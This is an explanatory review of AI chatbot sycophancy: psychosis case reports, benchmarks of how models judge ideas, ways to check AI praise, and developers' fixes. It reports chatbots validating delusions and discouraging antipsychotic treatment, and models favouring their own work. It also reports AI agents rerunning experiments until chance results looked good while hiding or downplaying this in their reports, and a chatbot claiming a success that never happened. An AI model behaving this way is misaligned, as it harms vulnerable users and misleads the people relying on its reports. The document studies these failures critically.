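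Individual cases show the order of events in more detail. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She had depression and anxiety, and took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o. Among other things, she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

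She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother. ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and said, "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

She was already short of sleep and searching for her brother before ChatGPT encouraged her, so she may already have been becoming ill. But in her chat logs, ChatGPT gave her new material and reassurance. Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helped her delusions form, unlike a television that a patient merely believes is sending messages.

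Her delusions returned three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept little while travelling. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. This suggests she could become psychotic without much validation. But the first episode may have made the second more likely, so the relapse doesn't show that the first would have happened without GPT-4o.

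Shah and Morrin report the case of a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He had taken a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in total over six nights. During this time he talked at length with GPT-4o, and later gave the researchers a transcript.

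When the man asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked why he was in hospital, it said other people could mistake his awakening for mania. It also gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. The transcript doesn't show him asking for flattery, though he may have in another chat.

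Shah and Morrin think the drugs more likely caused his illness, but the chatbot may still have interfered with his treatment. Doctors in the emergency department prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it. He refused it and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him. His account is clearer evidence of harm than the chatbot's praise, because it links the advice to a particular decision.

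He agreed to take olanzapine after doctors detained him in hospital, where his care plan included "no ChatGPT". He improved over the next two weeks, but he was also sleeping properly and no longer taking recreational drugs, so we can't tell whether keeping him away from the chatbot helped.

Other cases have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had exchanged thousands of messages with it over three months, but she had also been drinking energy drinks, probably had a viral illness, and had a family history of mood disorder. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder, so she might have become ill without the chatbot, perhaps later or less severely.

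The best candidate for a case of psychosis triggered by a chatbot is that of a Danish man in his twenties, which his psychiatrists described in August 2026. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, did not use drugs, and generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported this belief.

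He and his psychiatrists think he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. They may be right, but he was also finishing a master's thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, and some young adults have a first manic episode without any obvious trigger. He was well seven months after leaving hospital, which is too soon to rule out bipolar disorder. The hospital paid little attention to ChatGPT when he was admitted. His psychiatrist read the chat log only months later, after the man had contacted a journalist, so a search of hospital notes might have missed his case, the most persuasive so far.

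These reports are good evidence that chatbots can elaborate delusions and undermine treatment, but much weaker evidence that they trigger psychosis in healthy people. Case reports also can't show how often this happens, because psychiatrists are most likely to publish a case when the chatbot's role seems striking. In some cases, sleep loss and drug use came first, which fits the idea that heavy chatbot use is only a symptom of psychosis. But that idea doesn't explain why a patient would cite a chatbot's advice when refusing medication.

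### What study would settle the question?

Tests of how chatbots answer psychotic prompts can't show how those answers affect a patient. To distinguish between the three explanations, researchers need to know what people were like before they began using a chatbot heavily.

Sarma's team is inviting psychiatric patients at his university to share their chat logs, which it will compare with what it knows about their mental health. If the messages are dated, the team could check whether long night-time conversations started before or after the first symptoms. But researchers can't learn from patients alone how many people use chatbots in the same way and stay well. To find out, they would have to recruit a large group before anyone became ill, then track their chats, sleep, drug use and symptoms. Even then, some unmeasured cause, such as a bereavement, might lead to both heavy chatbot use and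 psychosis.

A randomised trial would deal with this problem, and it wouldn't need to expose anyone to extra flattery. Researchers could assign some patients who already use chatbots to a restriction like the one in Shah and Morrin's case. If those patients recovered faster or relapsed less often than patients receiving usual care, this would be strong evidence that chatbots make existing illness worse.

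Testing whether chatbots trigger new illness would take a much larger trial. When a company develops a version that is less likely to endorse delusions, it could release that version first to a randomly chosen half of the users who agree to take part, and link all participants' accounts to their health records. Suppose 3 in 10,000 people using the new version had a first psychotic episode within a year, compared with 3.6 in 10,000 using the old one. The trial would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more people than any hospital has as patients, but far fewer than the largest chatbot companies have as users.

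## How can someone check an idea that an AI has praised?

Most people who show an idea to a chatbot are in no danger of psychosis, but they still have to decide how much weight to give its approval. A chatbot's praise is evidence that an idea is good only if the chatbot gives less praise to bad ideas.

### What praise is worth

Suppose 5% of the ideas people bring to a chatbot are good, and the chatbot praises 95% of the good ones. Out of 2,000 ideas, 100 are good and 95 of those get praise. If the chatbot also praises 80% of the 1,900 bad ideas, that adds another 1,520, so only 95 of the 1,615 praised ideas are good. A praised idea then has a 5.9% chance of being good, compared with 5% for any idea. If the chatbot praises only 20% of the bad ideas, 95 of the 475 praised ideas are good, and the chance is 20%.

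Both chatbots respond to good ideas in the same way, so a user whose good idea is praised can't tell from the reply which one she is using. Even with the better chatbot, four out of five praised ideas are bad, because few of the ideas submitted to it are good.

The flatterer's lack of praise is more informative than its praise. It withholds praise from 5 good ideas and 380 bad ones, so an idea that it doesn't praise has only a 1.3% chance of being good. A lukewarm reply from a chatbot that praises ideas freely is therefore a good reason to doubt the idea.

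She can also estimate how often her chatbot praises bad ideas. She could give it ten plausible plans that really failed, with enough details changed that the model won't recognise them, rather than deliberately weak plans like those one user in Noshin and colleagues' study submitted. If the chatbot praises all ten, its praise means very little. If it praises two, the rate at which it praises bad plans could still be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so a test this small can show that a chatbot praises too freely but not that it judges ideas well.

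### How well do models judge ideas?

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for research proposals. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results, leaving only the hypothesis and the planned experiments. Twelve models judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. The researchers used a standard prompt and a strict one, which told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. They classed each proposal as sound or unsound based on the scores ICLR's reviewers had given the full paper.

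The last two columns of the table apply the average rates to the earlier example, in which 5% of ideas are good. (In the benchmark itself, 58% of the proposals were sound.)

| Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Chance of being sound if approved | Chance of being sound if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 8.7% | 4.0% |

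With the standard prompt, the models behaved much like the flatterer in the example. But nobody had told them that the proposals were the user's, so flattery can't explain the result. Models seem to be too optimistic about research plans even when they aren't trying to please the author.

The reviewers had seen each paper's results, which may have influenced their scores. To check this, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. The models were better at spotting gross errors. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their experiments with ones that did not match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

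Other studies have compared AI ratings with those of experts and found different levels of agreement. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 people. Three models then rated the same hypotheses, and none of the models' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The models' scores clustered just above the middle of the scale.

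*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports more favourable results. Two experts scored 50 research proposals, and the scores of the three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. The two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56. This comparison slightly favours the AI, because averaging two experts' scores removes some of their individual errors. The proposals also came from nine systems, so they probably varied more in quality than several hypotheses about one paper, which would make them easier to rank.

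Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard because experts are not very good at predicting which ideas will work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to spend about 100 hours each carrying out one idea about language technology. An AI had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

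Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers scored the AI's significantly higher than the human ones. Afterwards, the AI ideas' average overall score fell from 5.38 to 3.41 out of 10, while the human ideas' fell only from 4.60 to 3.97. This put the human ideas slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. Scores from before the ideas were tried were mostly only weakly related to scores from after. Among the AI's ideas, those that had seemed more exciting at first tended to seem less exciting once somebody had tried them.

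In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had experts compare AI proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success, so good writing may have helped the AI's ideas look better than they were.

Models can become better judges with special training. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a version of GPT-4.1 learned from thousands of past comparisons and could look up papers. Given two ideas about language technology, it predicted which would perform better with 64.4% accuracy, well ahead of human experts and the 50% expected from guessing. Someone using an ordinary chatbot doesn't get the benefit of that training.

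### Does it matter whose idea it is?

Sharma and colleagues found that an AI can rate the same work differently when the user claims it as their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested a related effect by labelling research proposals as the judging model's own work or someone else's. The labels changed the ratings of identical proposals, while the real author made no significant difference. The labels moved feasibility scores in the opposite direction from novelty and excitement scores.

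This matters because a chatbot has often rewritten or extended an idea before the user asks for a verdict. The earlier messages show the model which parts it wrote, so the conversation may act as a label. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work.

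Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. The bias does vary between models, and it was negligible in Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model that was one of the judges in *IdeaScientist*.

### Changing what the chatbot sees

The easiest check is to open a new conversation with memory turned off and describe the idea neutrally, as if a stranger had proposed it. The model's earlier praise then can't influence its assessment, and the description doesn't reveal which answer the user hopes for. Allan Brooks finally got a sceptical answer this way.

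Small changes in wording matter too. In *Check My Work?* (2025), models changed as many as 10 to 20% of their answers when the user mentioned a possible answer, usually to the one mentioned. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which phrasing something as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic models appeared. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context makes sycophancy worse, so the user should also leave out how much the project means to her.

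Starting a new conversation can remove only the bias that comes from the old one. The models tested in *SoundnessBench* had no earlier conversation to influence them, and they still approved most of the unsound proposals. Hiding who wrote the idea can likewise remove only the bias that comes from author labels, and the experiment on labels did not establish that it reliably does so.

The user can also ask for the strongest objection to the idea. This is more useful for finding problems than for getting a verdict, because a chatbot can produce an objection to anything. A strict verdict can be just as uninformative. Under the strict prompt in *SoundnessBench*, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, sound or unsound.

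The content of an objection can still be valuable if the user can check it. When a chatbot replies that no insurer will cover injuries from borrowed saws, the woman with the tool-lending app can phone three insurers. If they all offer cover, she can drop the objection, however forceful its wording. This check misses any problem that the model has no information about, such as a neighbour's plan to open a hire shop. It is also more likely to catch a glaring flaw than a subtle one.

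Chatbots can also make a new idea sound less original than it is. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged that 98% of them were unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The rest exaggerated what related papers had shown, which made the questions sound partly answered. Models recognised most of these exaggerations when they checked the full text of each paper separately. Someone who wants to know whether her idea is new can therefore ask the chatbot for a direct yes or no, then open the papers it cites to see whether they address the same idea.

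### Why several models agreeing is weak evidence

The value of asking a second model depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 5% of ideas are good, and three chatbots each praise 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will praise a bad idea only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and an idea they all praise has about an 85% chance of being good. If they all make the same mistakes, that chance is 20%, the same as after praise from one chatbot.

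Real models are somewhere in between, but their mistakes probably overlap because companies train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. Nine of the 12 models in *SoundnessBench* approved more than 70% of the unsound proposals, so they must often have approved the same ones.

Bao and colleagues use a simple equation to describe the same problem in a simulation of research that relies on AI. Applied to ratings of an idea, it would be

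rating = true quality + shared bias + the model's own error.

Averaging many models' ratings mostly cancels their individual errors, because some models err upward and others downward, but it doesn't reduce the bias they share. A user who asks ten chatbots would get a more stable answer and might mistake that stability for accuracy.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong. The user can ask each model which specific claim its verdict depends on, then check that claim elsewhere. If the user pastes one model's praise into another's chat, the second verdict is no longer independent of the first.

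### What an expert can add

An expert can recognise a known error, a misused technical term or an idea that somebody tried years ago, as Terence Tao did in Brooks's work. Si and colleagues found that experts are less reliable at predicting whether a new idea will succeed.

Experts also disagree with one another and have their own biases. Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. In their survey, scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they considered those hypotheses less novel. One expert's rejection is therefore weaker evidence against an unusual idea than against a conventional one.

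Human reviewers' opinions also depend on who they think wrote the work. In an experiment described in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet had written them rather than a computer program. Someone who wants an honest opinion of a poem may do best to show it without saying who or what wrote it.

An outsider's main difficulty is getting an expert to reply. Experts receive many grand theories and have little time, so the sender usually can't learn anything about the idea from their silence. A short question about one checkable step is more likely to get an answer than a hundred pages written by a chatbot.

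### Tests that the idea can fail

Opinions matter less when someone can try the idea. The woman with the tool-lending app might offer it to 100 households on nearby streets and ask each for a small refundable deposit. Before she starts, she should write down what result would count against the idea, such as fewer than 20 deposits within a month.

Suppose an app that will succeed has a 70% chance of passing this test, and one that will fail has a 10% chance. Passing would then raise a 5% chance of success to about 27%. That result is better evidence than praise from either chatbot in the first example because the test screens out more bad ideas, even though a successful app is less likely to pass it than to win the chatbots' praise.

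Fixing the prediction in advance stops the person testing the idea from loosening the standard for success later. It also stops them from repeating the test until the idea passes by chance. If a useless idea has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

Tests that an AI runs for a user can be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way of training models. Both systems reran almost identical experiments until random variation made weak methods look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report.

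A badly designed experiment can mislead people even if nobody is trying to get a particular result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot study that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who lets an AI run a test should look at the raw results, especially the failures, and count how many versions of the test the AI tried.

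Even careful experiments have limits. Neighbours may pay a deposit out of kindness, and a month-long trial on a few streets can't show whether people will still be lending drills in two years. For a novel or a painting, there may be no clear result to predict. A writer can give a chapter to readers who don't know her and see where they stop reading, but this measures whether the chapter holds their attention, which is only part of its quality.

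### When the discovery might be real

AI now proves major open theorems, so it is no longer reasonable to dismiss a claimed discovery just because it came from a conversation with an AI. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. Its research system, which ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs.

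Nobody has to accept this result because an AI was confident about it. The proof has a certificate from a proof checker called Lean, and human experts have gone through it and understood it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who shares the conjecture's name, wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Who wrote the proof and how impressive it sounds don't affect the result. In terms of the opening example, Lean is a judge that almost never approves a bad proof, so its approval is very strong evidence even for a claim that seemed unlikely.

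But Lean checks only the formal statement, which may not mean what its author thinks. Suppose an amateur wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. If the formal definition accidentally leaves out "only", every whole number greater than 1 counts as a prime. The theorem is then trivial, since 8 is 4 + 4 and 10 is 4 + 6, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it even if the file is titled "Goldbach's conjecture".

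An author can also make Lean accept a proof that has gaps. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and an author can add axioms that assume the claim being proved. Lean warns about "sorry" and can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Users should run these checks on their own computers, because a chatbot can report a success that never happened, as ChatGPT did to Brooks.

After that, somebody who knows the field has to read the definitions and the final statement. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so checking them is a much smaller favour to ask than checking the whole proof. A mathematician can also judge whether the theorem is new or interesting, which Lean can't do.

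A proof can show that a physics theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but only measurements can show whether those assumptions are true of the world. Many claimed discoveries would fail before the proof checker Lean had anything to check. Someone who thinks that numbers change over time, for example, doesn't have a theorem to prove until they have turned the idea into a precise statement and defined every term.

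## Can a chatbot be changed so that it stops endorsing bad ideas?

Checking an idea takes effort, and people whom a chatbot has already convinced may see no reason to do it. Developers could help more people by making chatbots less willing to endorse bad ideas. They can change a model's instructions or train it differently, and in tests both have made models much less likely to go along with delusions. There is far less evidence that models have become better judges of an ordinary business plan or short story.

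### Changing the instructions

A developer can add instructions to a chatbot's system prompt without retraining the model. De la Loza and Madisetti tried this in October 2026 with eight models and 1,280 simulated conversations. The instructions reduced the models' confirmation of delusional beliefs by 73.8%, and adding a self-reflection step increased the reduction only slightly, to 77%. The users were simulated, so the experiment did not test whether real people would give up false beliefs.

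Instructing a model to be stricter can also make it approve of fewer ideas without making it better at telling good ones from bad. In SoundnessBench, Ho and colleagues' test of how models judge research proposals, the strict prompt made models approve far fewer proposals, both sound and unsound. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 17.8 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16.3 with the strict one.

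The two results probably differ because the tasks are different. A model has enough information to reject the claim that aircraft are stealing somebody's thoughts, so the instruction only has to overcome the model's tendency to agree. Predicting whether a tool-lending app will succeed is much harder, and no instruction can supply judgement that the model lacks. Telling the model to state only facts isn't enough either. Chandra and colleagues found in their simulations that it can still select the facts that suit the user.

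After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to use training and system prompts to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy. It also promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, saying that one default can't suit everybody. This would help someone who wants a stern critic, but it would also let someone who enjoys praise ask for more of it.

### Training with clinicians

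In October 2025, OpenAI described how it had retrained GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or giving advice. The company wrote detailed guides to what the model should and shouldn't do, trained it to follow them, and measured how often it did.

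In one of its examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The retrained model acknowledges his fear but replies, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then suggests ways to calm down and people he could talk to.

OpenAI estimated that undesired replies had become 65% to 80% less common in conversations involving psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. The table shows its results for severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania. These results depend heavily on who did the measuring.

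| Measure | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% |
| OpenAI's automated test on difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies | GPT-4o | 39% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement, even though they compared the new model with an older one. OpenAI's own figures could still be right, because the conversations and the comparison models differed. But the automated test scored replies against the same guides OpenAI used in training, so a model could learn to satisfy the guides without satisfying clinicians to the same degree. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and inconsistent ratings tend to make a real improvement look smaller.

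OpenAI designed these changes for people who show signs of illness or distress. At the same time, it updated its written rules to tell ChatGPT to avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs that potentially relate to mental or emotional distress". A cheerful person with a new theory of numbers might show no distress. The woman with the tool-lending app certainly wouldn't show any, and these results don't indicate whether she would now get a more accurate opinion.

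### Why a model can pass a short test and fail a long one

The simplest way to test a model is to give it a single message and rate the reply. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a study in which Elaine Shen and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT this way. They wrote 79 statements suggesting symptoms such as grandiosity or suspicion, and 79 neutral ones of similar length and language. Two clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were.

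With the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the neutral ones. The difference in how often bad replies occurred is smaller than the difference in odds. If 5% of replies to neutral statements were inappropriate, for example, 43 times the odds would mean that about 69% of replies to psychotic statements were, or 14 times as many. GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, did better, with odds nine times as high for the psychotic statements.

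A model that does well on single messages could still fail in a long conversation, partly because it has more chances to fail. Suppose a model endorses a delusion in 1% of its replies. In a test of 79 single messages, it would make at most one mistake about 80% of the time. Over a conversation with 200 replies, it would have an 87% chance of endorsing the delusion at least once if its replies were independent.

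However, a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones, because it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Mehta and colleagues call this a double-edged sword. People want a chatbot to remember what it said and not contradict itself, but after one delusional reply, the same tendency makes another more likely.

Researchers have therefore built tests with longer conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns each, in which delusional themes gradually developed. All eight tended to perpetuate the delusions and offered safety advice in only about a third of the turns that called for it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns each to compare models in chat apps with the same models reached through an API, the connection software developers use. Most tests use the API, but a company's app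 may add instructions or memories that change the replies.

Even 20 turns is short compared with the conversations in which people have become deluded. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a conversation history of 116 turns. In it, one of the researchers talked to an earlier version of GPT-5 as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

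The team gave this history to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side of it. They then sent a new message from Lee, such as one saying he planned to stop taking his medication or cut off his family. They repeated most of the messages with only the first 50 turns of history, and again with no history. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and on protective behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

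| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's results show most clearly why short tests can mislead. Its risk score was 0.77 with no history, 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. When Lee asked about its inner life, it replied that it had no emotions or consciousness if it had no history, but "I am an emergent mind" if it had the full history. A test without any history would have made GPT-4o look less than half as risky as Grok, which scored 1.65 under the same condition.

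Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead gave more protective replies as the history grew. A longer history contained more evidence that Lee was ill, and these two models responded to it. They often took responsibility for the earlier replies before challenging his belief. A long conversation therefore does not necessarily worsen a model's judgement, and a short test can also underestimate a good model.

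The study was limited to one fictional man and usually one reply per message, and a single rater scored most of the replies. Because another model had written the history, the scores measure whether a model would continue an existing spiral, but not whether it would have started one.

In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues had newer models reply to 589 histories of real conversations, then compared those replies with the originals. Every model they tested produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than there were in the originals. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, also produced fewer when they ran it again.

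This second result means that some of the apparent progress isn't real. The researchers had selected the conversations because they were harmful, so a new set of replies would probably be milder on average even from the same model. The original chatbot may also have had memories or instructions that the test left out. It is fairer to compare the newer models with the repeat run of GPT-4o. Newer and larger models did not always do better, and neither did models that reasoned for longer before replying.

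The most recent model mentioned in these tests is GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so the scores may not reflect how the chatbots people use now behave.

A model can also respond well to obvious delusions and still flatter people in ordinary conversations. Willison quotes figures Anthropic published in May 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Questions on these topics rarely have a right answer, so it is hard to show that a flattering reply is false.

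### Does making a chatbot warmer make it less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) collected 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

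The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 7.4 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. This is troubling because sad users may most want a warm chatbot.

In another version of the test, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France was London. All the models then made more mistakes, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. But the gap was about 7 points even when the user expressed no opinion, so greater willingness to agree can explain only part of the increase in errors. The rest seems to come from a more general loss of accuracy.

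Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. When they trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, error rates stayed about the same or fell, so training on new text was not enough to cause the problem. Warm replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily have missed the problem. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

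A chatbot can be warm without being inaccurate. Nicholls and colleagues also rated the warmth of the five models they tested, and GPT-4o was the least warm. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were both warmer and much safer. Neither warmth nor praise was consistently associated with risk in that study.

The two studies are compatible if accuracy suffers when developers train for warmth alone. The models learned a tone from the rewritten replies, but no examples were chosen to show how a friendly reply can also correct someone. Companies can include such examples, as OpenAI did with its clinicians' ideal replies. The experiments also used factual questions, and nobody has repeated them with business plans or poems, where errors would be harder to count.

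### What developers' written rules require

OpenAI trains its models to follow a public document called the *Model Spec*. The October 2025 version gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override the highest-level rules, but hints in the conversation can override the weakest, which are called guidelines. OpenAI prefers to make as many rules as possible into guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

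Under a rule in the same version, the model's own earlier messages have no authority and should not influence how it interprets the higher rules. A model that followed this rule perfectly would not defend a theory of numbers merely because it had praised the theory an hour before. In DelusionEval, a longer conversation history still led GPT-5.4 to give more delusional replies, which suggests that training has not fully achieved this.

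OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should now approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side. It should not treat a user's wish to hear a particular view as a request for it. The woman with the app could ask for a sales pitch and get one, but if she only sounded excited, the model should still assess the idea impartially.

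The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec contains much less guidance on style. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had removed headings such as "be warm". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the loss of "love humanity" and "be curious", which he doesn't regard as matters of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give the model little help with difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for feedback on ideas, where most cases are difficult.

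Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules for action. Under the constitution, Claude should be tactful without being dishonest, and should avoid even white lies. It is easier to tell when a model has broken a rule, but a general commitment to honesty may apply better to situations that nobody foresaw. No experiment has compared how well the two approaches prevent flattery.

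Giving a model good rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models still don't fully follow the latest version. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure how closely its models follow the Spec. These tests can show where a model breaks a rule, but not whether the rule is right.

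### When a chatbot disagrees too much

A model can also go wrong by disputing sound ideas or treating unusual ones as signs of illness. When Nicholls and colleagues sent Grok a message about a malevolent being in the mirror, it confirmed the haunting and told the user to drive an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backwards. The researchers think Grok often mistook such messages for requests to write fiction together. But some people do want help with a ghost story, and a model that responded to every such message with concern for the user's mental health would be useless to them.

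Psychosis is so rare that even a fairly accurate system for detecting it would mostly flag people who are well. A gentle question would do most of them little harm, but telling them they seem unwell could insult them and might discourage them from sharing odd ideas again.

Most tests that use delusional conversations can't detect whether a model is too suspicious. Every message that Nicholls and colleagues sent was meant to be worrying, so a model that answered everything with doubt and a referral to a doctor would have scored extremely well. Shen and colleagues included neutral messages, but these could show only whether a model handles ordinary remarks sensibly. A better test would mix delusional claims with strange but sound ones, such as a surprising new theorem described in an amateur's words, and check whether the model responds to them differently.

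People also disagree about how firmly a chatbot should respond. One grader in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* criticised GPT-5 for continuing to discuss a user's ideas when it could have ended the conversation. Another noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims but often began with a short remark that seemed to validate them. Some readers would see these replies as too soft, and others as a reasonable way to keep somebody talking.

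In a passage of the 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model fails if it "optimizes for immediate approval", but risks paternalism if it privately decides what people "really" want. The model should point out consequences that a user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to the user, without turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

In one example in the Spec, a user who once asked the chatbot to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. The chatbot should ask whether the user means to make an exception. Ordering the cake at once or flatly refusing would break the rules. This works because the user has already said what they want in the long run. Someone who brings a chatbot a new theory has usually given it no such instruction.

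### Commercial and legal pressure

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have a perverse incentive to train chatbots to be sycophantic, because people prefer sycophantic replies and are more willing to return to a chatbot that gives them. A company that made a chatbot more critical might lose users to a rival, even if the chatbot's advice improved.

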